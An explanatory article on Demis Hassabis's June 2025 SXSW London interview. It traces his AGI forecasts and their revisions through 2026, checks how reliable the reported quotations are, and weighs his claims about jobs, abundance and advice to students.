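# Demis Hassabis at SXSW London, June 2025: his forecasts on AGI, jobs and international rules

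## The interview and what was said there

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On 2 June 2025, as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he gave a half-hour interview at the first SXSW London, an offshoot of the South by Southwest festival of music, film and technology in Austin, Texas. He estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five to ten years away. He uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He also expected AI to create valuable new jobs, told students to keep studying science and mathematics, and called for international cooperation on AI rules while doubting that it would come soon. Later accounts often mix these remarks with others he made elsewhere in the same few weeks.

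### Hassabis, and what he means by AGI

Before DeepMind, Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist. McDowell (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Hassabis remembers telling investors in 2010 that he planned to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. "But we really meant it," he said. The best-known result so far is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. It earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper half of the chemistry Nobel. *Fireside Chat*, a transcript from the Indian Institute of Science, quotes the citation for their half, "for protein structure prediction." David Baker received the other half for computational protein design.

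Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind at the time of the interview. On 5 August 2026, he stepped down to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily running. In his note to staff, published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture" and that he felt AGI was "close at hand". He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

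Thirteen days before SXSW London, Hassabis explained what he means by AGI in an interview at Google's developer conference, I/O, that The Singju Post transcribed in full. He called his notion "a more theoretical construct", based on what the human brain, as an architecture, is able to do. A system would have to show the range of things that the best humans in history did with that architecture, and he named Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He said that a more modest milestone, a machine that can do what a typical person can do, would matter a great deal for the economy, but he would not call it AGI.

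He added that AGI must be consistent. Anyone could find an obvious flaw in the chatbots of 2025 within minutes, he said, but a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in AGI. VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* has the same passages in nearly the same words, so the transcript appears accurate here.

Reporters at the festival used looser definitions of AGI. CNBC's *AI, trade and $24 socks* (2025) describes it as AI "smarter than humans", while Eadicicco and Stewart's CNN article, *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*, describes it as AI that would "broadly match human-level intelligence". A machine that did most office work as well as a competent employee might satisfy the CNN wording but would fall well short of Einstein and Mozart. Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years is therefore bolder than it looks in a headline.

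### The half hour on stage

SXSW London's listing, *A Conversation on AI with One of Its Most Influential Figures* (2025), places the session in the afternoon on the festival's own stage at the Truman Brewery in east London, with live captions. SXSW London described it as a "fireside chat", an informal one-to-one interview. Francine Lacqua, an anchor and editor-at-large at Bloomberg, asked the questions. Arjun Kharpal, a CNBC reporter, arrived about half an hour early, but the queue was already too long, so he watched on a screen in the media lounge. Other sessions were crowded that day too. Bass (2025), in *Among the first*, recalls oversubscribed sessions and clashing timetables, and IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, put the festival's attendance at more than 20,000 pass-holders.

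Several reports between them preserve most of what Hassabis said. The news agency AFP covered the talk, and The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025) is a reprint of its story. CNBC worked a few quotations into a diary of the day. heise online's *Nobel Prize winner*, from a German technology site, is almost all paraphrase. Quantum Zeitgeist's *DeepMind CEO Warns AI is 'Overhyped' in Short Term but 'Underestimated'* has the longest verbatim passages, and ClickZ's *Demis Hassabis on the Frontier of Intelligence* is a summary from an unofficial newsletter about the festival. These were his main claims:

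- AGI is five to ten years away, a figure found in both Quantum Zeitgeist and ClickZ.
- AI is "a little bit overhyped in the short term", in the wording of Quantum Zeitgeist, and yet people underestimate how much it will change over ten years or so.
- AGI will be "bigger" than the Industrial Revolution or the internet in its effect on society, as CNBC reported.
- AI will create "new very valuable jobs" over the next five to ten years, above all for technically able people, according to NDTV's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabis On What He Would Study*.
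- Students should still take science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and NDTV has him saying he would choose them again himself.
- AI could bring "radical abundance and economic prosperity", which, in Quantum Zeitgeist's account, society would have to share fairly.
- Rules for AI must adapt as the technology changes and need cooperation between countries, which he told the audience looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", as The Star quotes him.
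- AI can shorten drug development from years to weeks, though heise online adds his proviso that the drugs must still go through clinical tests and approval.
- Robotics lags behind, but heise online has him expecting real breakthroughs within three to five years at most.

Hassabis also wanted an AI that would answer his email in his own style. He admired the latest AI-made video but thought it could not yet move an audience. He said more than 2.5 million researchers were using AlphaFold. He expected the first AGI systems to carry an "imprint" of the values of their makers and the culture around them.

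### How far to trust the quotations

No video or full transcript of the talk appears to be public. Kharpal watched a feed, but Armstrong's column in the London business paper City AM, *London SXSW in review*, lists live streaming among the things the festival should have offered. Any exact quotation therefore depends on what reporters and caption software captured.

The remarks on international cooperation are the best supported. Quantum Zeitgeist and AFP give the same sentences in the same order, including the phrase "the technology is across all borders". Quantum Zeitgeist also has a stammer and the closing words "or jurisdictions", which are missing from the AFP version. This would fit an agency reporter tidying the speech and a machine transcribing it unedited. The jobs passage is nearly as well supported, because CNBC and NDTV both have the line about "technically savvy people who are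 at the forefront".

Quantum Zeitgeist's long passages read like automatic captions and contain errors. They have AlphaFold going "from adventure" to standard tool, where Hassabis probably said "invention", and they have him ask of creativity "what does it evolve?", where he presumably said "involve". Live captions at the festival could be badly wrong. *Inside SXSW London*, a review by the brand consultancy Wolff Olins, reports that they turned "Gen AI" into "Jedi". Quantum Zeitgeist's passages are good evidence for what he talked about and roughly how he put it, but too error-prone to rely on for a single odd word.

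ClickZ calls for more caution because it puts quotation marks around sentences that look like condensed versions of what he said. It drops the qualifier from "a little bit overhyped" in the longer text, giving "It's overhyped in the short term", and its version of his email joke differs from the one that circulated through the Guardian. heise online's English text is a machine-assisted translation of a German paraphrase, so "overrated", its word for AI in 2025, is two steps removed from "overhyped". It also wrongly calls Hassabis "the chemist", though his Nobel Prize was in Chemistry.

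The AGI forecast has some of the weakest support. AFP, CNBC and heise online give no date for AGI. The figure of five to ten years comes from Quantum Zeitgeist and ClickZ, and neither quotes him giving it. There is still good reason to believe it, because Hassabis had given the same range before. He spoke of "a five to 10 year time scale" at I/O in May, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reports the same range from an earlier briefing in DeepMind's London office. If he had given a different number on 2 June, somebody would surely have reported it.

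### Interviews that later accounts run together

Hassabis gave a separate interview to CNN's Anna Stewart at the same festival. In both interviews he wanted international agreement and blamed geopolitics for its absence. But the two worries in CNN's headline, that bad actors will misuse AI and that guardrails for autonomous systems are missing, come from the Stewart interview. So does his hedge about whether better jobs will replace lost ones, "We'll see if that happens this time."

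The date "around 2030" comes from Google I/O on 20 May. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz was interviewing Hassabis on stage when Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, joined them unannounced. Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before and Hassabis said "just after", and Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) merged the two answers in its headline. Hassabis's SXSW forecast of five to ten years is consistent with his answer at I/O, since it runs from 2030 to 2035. However, giving 2030 as the SXSW forecast reports only the early end of that range.

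The worst confusion came from an interview with WIRED, published in the same week as the festival. Burleigh (2025) drew on it for the Fortune story *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, whose headline has Hassabis predicting that humanity will "colonize the galaxy" in 2030. Hassabis had said that if everything went well, people would travel to the stars, and "that will begin to happen in 2030". Wilkins (2025) mocked the same quotation in the Futurism article *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, and also cited a 50 percent chance of AGI within five to ten years. That article credits WIRED, but the picture above it shows Hassabis at SXSW London, so a hurried reader could easily think he made the remark there. None of the reports of the stage talk mentions colonising the galaxy.

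Quotations from two other interviews could also be mistaken for remarks at SXSW. On the podcast Hard Fork in May, Hassabis said that "new, more valuable, usually more interesting jobs" would follow disruption, as quoted in Karmactive's *Artificial Intelligence To Reshape Job Market By 2035 Warns DeepMind CEO* (2025). He told Lacqua something similar at SXSW. In a later interview with the Guardian, he said that AI's effect would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", whereas CNBC quoted him on the SXSW stage as saying only "bigger". PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* ran the Guardian quotation beside a photograph from the SXSW stage, with a caption that gives the session a second title, "Frontiers of AI".

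### What the press chose, and how reviewers judged the festival

Among the reports of the talk, only ClickZ led with Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years. AFP opened with the difficulty of international cooperation. heise online took its headline from his comparison with electrification, and Quantum Zeitgeist from his remark about hype. The Indian outlets led with his advice to students, NDTV with what he would study today and Rediff (2025) with his plea to put science and mathematics before the latest trend. In the Guardian, *DeepMind chief hopes AI can take daily grind out of email* (Savage, 2025) began with email, as did PC Gamer's *DeepMind boss 'would pay thousands of dollars per month'*. The AGI forecast probably got little prominence because he had been giving it for months and a more precise one had just come out of I/O.

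Jackson (2025), in *AI Future Debated Among Global and Tech Leaders at First SXSW London*, combined the AFP and CNBC reports for TechRepublic and suggested that the remark on geopolitics "could be another jab at the US", though Hassabis names no country in the passage quoted. The organisers, SXSW London, listed the talk among the festival's top moments and summed it up with the comparison to the Industrial Revolution.

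Reviewers of the whole festival disagreed about how prominent AI had been. Patel wrote in *A perspective from SXSW London* that it "dominated the conversation", though speakers treated it more as a creative partner than as a threat. Wolff Olins found it everywhere but "no longer the main event", describing it as an operating system under the other subjects. Both reviews come from people who work in branding and communications, who would notice AI's uses in marketing before its risks.

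Armstrong was harsher, writing that the conference stage lacked sharpness and at times seemed made for "safe Linkedin soundbites". He had not seen every panel, and he was criticising the programme in general, not AI or Hassabis in particular. But his criticism partly fits this talk, because Hassabis had publicly given both the forecast of five to ten years and the reassurance about jobs the month before, in much the same words.

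## The forecast of AGI in five to ten years

At SXSW London in June 2025, Hassabis forecast that AGI would arrive in five to ten years, between mid-2030 and mid-2035. He had forecast an earlier arrival that January, and by October 2026 he had shortened his estimate to two or three years. He based these forecasts on a list of things AI could not yet do and a guess at how many discoveries it would take to make them possible.

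### What the systems of 2025 lacked

In London, Hassabis named inconsistency and limited inventiveness as gaps between current AI and AGI. AI could find new strategies, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had done in the board game Go, but according to ClickZ's summary, it could not yet invent an entirely new framework. Kantrowitz (2025) had recorded a longer list that January in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, including reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones).

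In WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), a video interview released the day after the SXSW talk, he explained what he meant by inconsistency. Some systems could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, he said, yet AI still made mistakes in high-school maths or miscounted the letters in a word. Nobody would expect that of a person, and he took it as a sign that the systems were not fully generalising. A program can play Go at world-champion level, but Hassabis asked Kantrowitz whether a system could have invented the game.

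At Google I/O in May 2025, Hassabis said that AGI might need only "one or two more new breakthroughs", along with pushing existing methods as far as they would go. He thought the new reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, might already be part of one breakthrough. As evidence, he recalled that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero played at about master level when they gave their first idea, and far above world-champion level when they could think ahead, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He put the difference at more than 600 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player should take about 97 percent of the points. He expected larger gains in the real world, but said they would be harder to achieve because a program can model a board game easily, whereas its model of the real world contains errors that compound over a long plan.

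In December 2025 he still guessed that AGI would need one or two breakthroughs. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes him comparing their size to that of AlphaGo or the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He did not explain to WIRED or at I/O how he would turn one or two such breakthroughs into a number of years, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

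He had another reason for expecting AGI around 2030. On the Hard Fork podcast in May 2025, he said that DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI as roughly a 20-year mission in 2010 and that "amazingly, we're on track", according to Benzinga's *Why Google's Demis Hassabis Disagrees With Co-Founder Sergey Brin*. The 2030 date therefore predates the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. His interviews don't show whether the early estimate reflected unusual foresight or whether a number from an old business plan has biased his later estimates towards 2030.

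### Overhyped and underestimated

At SXSW, Hassabis said AI was overhyped in the short term because "it couldn't be any more hyped", as quoted by Quantum Zeitgeist. This is a point about the amount of attention AI gets, and it commits him to little. He had been more specific at I/O, where he called the hype about AGI overblown because chatbots were too inconsistent to count as general. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped* covers a podcast on which he made the same two claims.

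The two halves are consistent, since one concerns the products of 2025 and the other the world of 2035. The second half is harder to reconcile with his guess to WIRED that AGI would change things gradually, because factories and robots still have to obey physical laws. He said its full effect on the physical world might take "another decade plus". If AGI came in 2030 or later, that effect would arrive in the 2040s. Most of the enormous change he expected by 2035 would then have to come from weaker systems, or from work done entirely on computers.

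By his own account, the first half proved too cautious about the short term. At Stanford in May 2026, according to McDowell's transcript, he said one reason for urgency was that "several things that I thought were maybe a bit further out" had already arrived.

### What "maybe 50 percent" leaves out

Steven Levy, WIRED's interviewer, suggested that AGI was about five years away. Hassabis replied that "in the next five to 10 years, that would be maybe 50% chance".

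Taken literally, his forecast is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives between mid-2030 and mid-2035. The other 50 percent covers AGI before mid-2030, after mid-2035 or never, and he did not say how he would divide it. If he gave 10 percent to the years before mid-2030, for example, 40 percent would remain for after mid-2035 or never. He may instead have meant that the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50 percent at some point in that period, in which case he could be fairly confident of AGI by 2035.

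His remarks at Davos in January 2026 favour the looser reading. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, the moderator Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded him that a year earlier he had given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of the decade, and he said he was "still on the same kind of timeline". If AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2030 and another 50 percent chance of arriving in the following five years, it would have no chance of arriving later, and he can hardly have meant that. PC Gamer also quotes him as telling the Guardian that AGI might come at "the lower end" of five to ten years. His middle estimate was probably around 2030 all along, with considerable uncertainty about how much later AGI might come. On either reading, a headline saying that AGI will arrive in five to ten years presents a 50 percent chance as a firm prediction.

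### How the dates moved

Hassabis began to sound more urgent in the spring of 2026. In April he called AGI very likely within five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). At Google I/O in May he said "around 2030, plus or minus a year", according to PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reports that he now thought 2029 was possible. A few weeks later he discussed AGI with Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, at a lecture transcribed as *The Future of AI* (2026).

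Hassabis's latest revision comes from a Wall Street Journal profile in October. Kanchwala (2026) reports it for India's Free Press Journal in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, and InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) names the interviewer as Ben Cohen. Both paraphrase his forecast as two to three years, but the words they quote are vaguer: "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

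| Date | Occasion | What he said | Dates implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Interview in London | "probably three to five years away" | early 2028 to early 2030 | Kantrowitz |
| 20 May 2025 | Google I/O | "just after" 2030, and also a "five to 10 year time scale" | just after 2030; mid-2030 to mid-2035 | The Singju Post |
| 2 June 2025 | SXSW London | five to ten years | mid-2030 to mid-2035 | Quantum Zeitgeist, ClickZ |
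| 3 June 2025 (release) | WIRED interview | "maybe 50% chance" in five to ten years | even odds, mid-2030 to mid-2035 | WIRED |
| December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco | "5 to 10 years away" | late 2030 to late 2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | Davos | no change from 50 percent by the end of the decade | even odds by about 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| April 2026 | Interview | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
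| May 2026 | Google I/O | around 2030, give or take a year; 2029 possible | 2029 to 2031 | PCMag, Axios |
| About June 2026 | Lecture with Wendy Hall | "50% chance of 2030"; also "around four or five years" | even odds by 2030; mid-2030 to mid-2031 | *The Future of AI* |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Kanchwala |

The web page for the lecture with Hall is dated 15 July 2026, but Hall refers to London Tech Week, a June event, as "next week", so the lecture probably took place earlier. The Paper reports that at Stanford Hassabis forecast AGI in three to five years, with an error of no more than a year. McDowell's transcript of that talk gives 2030 plus or minus a year, so the newspaper seems to have converted the date into a range and then added the margin a second time. "Plus or minus a year" is also a far more confident forecast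 than even odds by 2030, though he made the two only weeks apart.

In the 16 months between SXSW and the October profile, the near end of his range moved 20 months earlier, from June 2030 to October 2028, and the far end moved 68 months earlier, from June 2035 to October 2029. The range narrowed from five years to one. If he had kept to his SXSW dates, he would have told the Journal that AGI was between three years eight months and eight years eight months away.

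The dates in the table do not move steadily closer, however. "Five to ten years" meant dates half a year later in December 2025 than in June, so all of the shortening happened in 2026. His range in October 2026 also falls entirely within the one he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025. The Paper calls the new forecast his most urgent yet, which is true in years remaining, but its earliest date is about nine months later than that of the January 2025 forecast. His forecast appears to have moved out to the 2030s by SXSW and then back, so an account that starts there would show only the sharp move towards the present.

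He gave reasons for the change during 2026. Axios reports growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. He told Semafor in May that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. Coding agents were also making AI engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement" because people were still running the process. The Paper cites progress at his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, as one basis for the October revision, but does not quote him making that link, and the company had not yet begun its first human trial.

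### The Einstein test

Hassabis's Einstein test is meant to make the most demanding part of his definition of AGI checkable. He raised the idea in January 2025, when he asked Kantrowitz whether AI could have come up with relativity using only the information Einstein had. By 2026 the idea had become a procedure with two versions.

At the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915 (the IISc transcript says "1950", evidently a slip). At I/O in May, he said the cut-off should be 1901 and the system should reach the discoveries Einstein began publishing in 1905, including special relativity and an explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

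The versions are difficult in different ways. A system with a 1911 cut-off would already have special relativity and Einstein's first steps towards a theory of gravity, and would need to make one very deep advance. With a 1901 cut-off, it would have to make several advances in separate parts of physics and notice for itself which puzzles mattered. Noticing which puzzles matter looks closer to coming up with the question, which Hassabis described at Davos as the highest level of scientific creativity.

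Both versions would be hard to run. Every current frontier model was trained on text about relativity, so someone would have to train a new one only on old texts, and a single page of later physics could spoil the result. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1901 than a modern model is usually trained on. Hassabis has not said how many attempts or how much prompting the system would get.

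A machine that passed Hassabis's strict test for AGI would also match a typical person. Someone who gives even odds on AGI in his sense by 2030 must therefore give at least even odds, and probably much better, on a machine that only matches a typical person by then. On Hard Fork, Hassabis gave his strict standard as the reason his date was later than Sergey Brin's, saying, "I have quite a high bar." A high bar also protects a forecaster, because he can keep saying AGI has not arrived long after other people have declared it achieved.

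### Objections to the date

The most serious objection is that the abilities he lists as missing may take longer to develop than his forecast allows. Researchers have worked on several of them for decades, and papers on hierarchical planning by learning systems go back to the early 1990s. He also does not seem sure that the list is complete. AI has a long record of premature optimism, beginning in the 1950s, when the field's founders hoped for major progress in a single summer.

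Suppose AGI requires five abilities that current systems lack, and each has an 80 percent chance of being solved by 2030. If the five are independent, the chance of having all of them by then is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. For an even chance of having all five, each would need a chance of about 87 percent. People who estimate each ability separately would probably arrive at later dates than people who estimate AGI as a whole.

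Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs would be enough, which implies that the missing abilities are not independent, since one discovery could supply several. He said at the lecture with Hall that scaling might solve some of them without any breakthrough. Changes in his list of missing abilities give this some support. The list included reasoning in January 2025 and again in the WIRED interview. Eight months after that interview, at the Indian Institute of Science, he named creativity, continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as gaps, but not reasoning. Removing one item in about a year is decent progress, though the remaining ones may well be harder.

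PC Gamer's Jess Kinghorn, responding to the Guardian interview, found AGI hard to believe in while language models still made things up and flattered their users. Hassabis would agree about these flaws, which are part of his case that AGI had not arrived. But the flaws are weak evidence of how soon they will be fixed. Kinghorn also wrote that the head of an AI laboratory "stands to gain a lot from continuing investment in AI", while acknowledging that Hassabis knows the subject.

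Hassabis has a commercial motive to forecast AGI soon, but it predicts his behaviour poorly, since for most of this period his dates were later than his rivals'. At Davos Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, stood by a forecast of Nobel-level AI across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis argued that it would take longer because people can check code and mathematics quickly, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. Brin had joked that Hassabis was "sandbagging", or understating what he could deliver. At Stanford Hassabis called some of his peers "way too certain" and suggested that raising money might lie behind some of the messaging.

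He admits to another motive. He told Axios in May 2026 that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" language to get governments and economists to prepare. When Hall told him at the lecture that she did not expect AGI by 2030, he answered that a later date would be welcome because it would leave more time to get ready, and that his point was that "it might be sooner". Someone giving a warning has good reason to emphasize the early end of the range. This seems a better reason to discount his recent dates than the value of Alphabet's shares.

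### The list against the results of 2026

AI systems have since done some of what he said they could not. On planning, Semafor reported in May 2026 that Google had shown its Antigravity 2.0 product building an operating system by itself for less than $1,000, a job that would once have taken teams of engineers months.

Whether AI can invent depends largely on what counts as invention. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2025 that AGI would have to come up with its own scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones. At Davos a year later, he made the same distinction between solving a conjecture and posing one.

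An AI proof of a famous conjecture would not meet that standard, however original its method, because a person posed the question. But a proof that relied on a wholly new idea would count against Hassabis's flat statement to WIRED that AI systems could not "do true invention."

Consistency is the item that has progressed least. At the lecture with Hall, Hassabis still said that AI systems were "not consistent enough" and "nowhere near" the creativity of the best scientists. Over the following four months, he shortened his forecast by more than a year.

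By then, others had stopped forecasting AGI. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that at the release of the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared that humanity had entered the age of AGI. The article gives the remark only in Chinese and without defining AGI, and entering the age of AGI is a looser claim than having built it. Three days later, according to the same article, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said on a podcast that AGI was here, but that the chance of thousands of AI agents building a company like Nvidia was zero. Hassabis would not call that AGI, and seven weeks after Brockman's remark he still put AGI two to three years away.

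## Jobs, abundance and advice to students

At SXSW London, Hassabis predicted that AI would create valuable new jobs over the next five to ten years, and that AGI could later bring "radical abundance", his phrase for an economy in which energy, medicine and goods are plentiful. He said much less about who would lose work in the meantime, or how people would share the gains. By late 2026, American data showed young people falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, though no mass unemployment.

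### Why he expected better jobs

Hassabis expected AI to bring a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. According to NDTV, he was confident that people would adapt. CNBC quotes him as saying that AI tools would "supercharge" technically able people, who would then "achieve superhuman things". He told WIRED that the most productive people might become about ten times more productive if they grew up with the tools.

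As evidence that the new jobs would be good ones, Hassabis told WIRED that the internet and mobile phones had created better jobs than those they replaced, but he added, "We'll see if it's different this time." He gave Eadicicco and Stewart of CNN nearly the same caveat. CNBC and NDTV report no such caveat from his SXSW appearance, so their readers got a firmer forecast than he was giving elsewhere that week.

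Hassabis's promise of new jobs covered the next five to ten years, and he also expected AGI in five to ten years. The promise therefore extended only to about the time he expected a machine that could do those jobs. In October 2026 he shortened his AGI forecast to two or three years, which also shortened the period in which his reassurance could hold.

His comparison with the Industrial Revolution also grew. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he told the Guardian the change would be ten times bigger and also ten times faster. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he later explained on the 20VC podcast that he meant a change "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". Taken literally, ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much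 change per year.

The speed of change Hassabis expects makes earlier technologies a less reassuring precedent for jobs. An economy can adjust to a century of change largely through retirement, as older workers leave a declining trade and their grandchildren train for another. But when a job disappears within a decade, most of the people doing it are still of working age and need to earn a living.

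### Amodei's warning

Five days before the SXSW talk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a much darker forecast. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Axios described how employers might stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally swap workers for AI agents. Amodei also expected great benefits. He described a scenario in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, but a fifth of people have no job.

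The two men largely agreed on the facts of mid-2025. Hassabis told WIRED that economists saw little change so far and that AI seemed to be "additive". Axios likewise cited Anthropic's research showing that people mainly used AI models to help them do a job. Hassabis gave no figure for jobs lost or for unemployment, so both men's forecasts could come true. Employers could cut half of junior office jobs while technically able people moved into valuable new ones.

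Amodei expected severe job losses by 2030, whereas Hassabis thought the likeliest outcome "for the next few years" was that people would get more done. Much of this disagreement probably comes from their AGI dates, since someone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2027 has reason to expect job losses sooner than someone who puts AGI in the 2030s. Hassabis was less optimistic about the period after AGI, which he called "uncharted territory" in the World Economic Forum podcast of his Davos session with Amodei. He also put less emphasis on jobs than Amodei did, telling CNN that misuse and loss of control worried him more.

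Amodei's position has moved back and forth since. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in May 2026 he invoked the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Amodei said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people would do the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive, the same multiple Hassabis gave WIRED.

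Whether a tenfold gain in productivity creates or destroys jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose lawyers become ten times as productive and their fees fall to a tenth. If clients buy ten times as much legal work, the number of lawyers stays the same. If they buy only three times as much, seven lawyers in ten have no work, and if they buy thirty times as much, the profession triples. Neither man has estimated how much more customers would buy, and the amount surely differs between occupations.

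Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". By June he was arguing that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". A month later Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, then 4.2 percent, and that he did not expect it to cause a noticeable one within a year. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents both positions. McCrory's near-term view seems closer to Hassabis's than to that of Amodei, his chief executive.

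### Could AGI do the new jobs too?

Steven Levy of WIRED pointed out to Hassabis that if AGI can do everything people can do, it can presumably do the new jobs as well. Hassabis called this "the next question" and said there would be things people would not want a machine to do. An AI might help a doctor with diagnosis, or even be a kind of doctor. But he said of nursing, "I don't think you'd want a robot to do that," because human empathy is part of the care.

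Hassabis concedes Levy's point about what machines could do and relies instead on what people prefer. That preference may still protect a lot of work. Nursing, childcare and teaching employ millions of people, and many of the people being cared for or taught would probably object to a machine. But patients might accept a robot nurse if the alternative were a long wait or no nurse at all. The preference also does little to protect programmers or engineers, whose customers mostly care whether the product works, and those are the careers his advice best prepares students for.

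Economists have another reply to Levy, which Hassabis did not use. Even if AGI were better than people at everything, computing power would be limited, so its owners would use it where it earned most and people could do the rest. Under this principle, called comparative advantage, people would still have useful work, but it might not pay enough to live on. A full answer would therefore also need to cover where people's income would come from.

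### Radical abundance and who gets it

Hassabis thinks AGI would create abundance by first solving what he calls root-node problems, scientific problems whose solutions make many others possible. His examples to WIRED were curing diseases and finding new energy sources, including fusion, better batteries and room-temperature superconductors. He thinks these solutions would make other things cheap.

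He used water to show how. Most countries have a coastline and could desalinate seawater, but the process takes so much energy that mainly rich countries use it. If fusion made energy almost free, fresh water would stop being scarce, and countries would have less reason to fight over rivers. The example works up to a point, but the water would be cheap rather than free because someone would still have to build the plants and lay the pipes.

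In the transcript of the WIRED video, he says that people will begin to colonise the galaxy "in the next 20, 30 years". The printed interview gives 2030, probably because someone joined the two numbers. In February 2026 he put a "new golden era of discovery" 10 to 15 years away (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). That would be 2036 to 2041, well after his dates for AGI, so AI could be replacing workers for several years before it makes their food, housing or medicine cheap.

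At SXSW, Hassabis said the gains from AI should be "fairly shared" and "fairly distributed", according to Quantum Zeitgeist. He told CNN that society would need a way to distribute the extra productivity. He did not say who should distribute the gains, whether to do it through taxes, public services or shares in AI companies, or whether people in countries without an AI industry would get anything. He also did not say what Google, which stands to collect a good part of the gains, should give up.

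Levy objected that the world already has great abundance and does not share it fairly. Hassabis agreed that people were bad at collaborating and blamed a zero-sum mentality that comes from living on a finite planet. He thought fair division would become "much more likely" once people felt that energy and raw materials were almost limitless. He called this a hope and wanted philosophers, social scientists and economists to work on it.

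The weakness in this hope is ownership, because whoever owns a fusion plant can decide what to charge for its energy, even if the supply is almost unlimited. Abundance makes it easier to share but does not oblige anyone to do so. In his 2026 lecture with Wendy Hall, recorded in *The Future of AI*, Hassabis warned against an outcome that benefited only a "handful of companies, a handful of people", but he still did not propose a way to prevent it.

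Amodei had at least suggested a mechanism to Axios, a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models to the government for redistribution. He said the tax was not in his own economic interest. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars, but to raise even $1 trillion a year at that rate, the companies would need about $33 trillion in annual revenue, roughly the size of the US economy. A small tax on AI companies could pay for retraining, but it could not replace the wages of a fifth of the workforce.

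At an appearance with Hassabis in Athens in September 2025, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that if people saw no personal benefit while a few companies created "obscene wealth", this would be "a recipe for significant social unrest", according to AP's *Google's top AI scientist says 'learning how to learn' will be next* (2025). Hassabis expects abundance to make people more willing to share, but Mitsotakis was worried about what happens if a few companies get rich before most people benefit, which seems the more likely order.

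### What he told students to do

At SXSW, Hassabis advised students to learn the fundamentals of mathematics, physics and computer science to understand "how these systems are put together". According to NDTV, he said he would also be "hacking around with those tools". His practical suggestions to WIRED included modifying open-source models, fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular task) and learning to write the standing instructions that govern how a model behaves.

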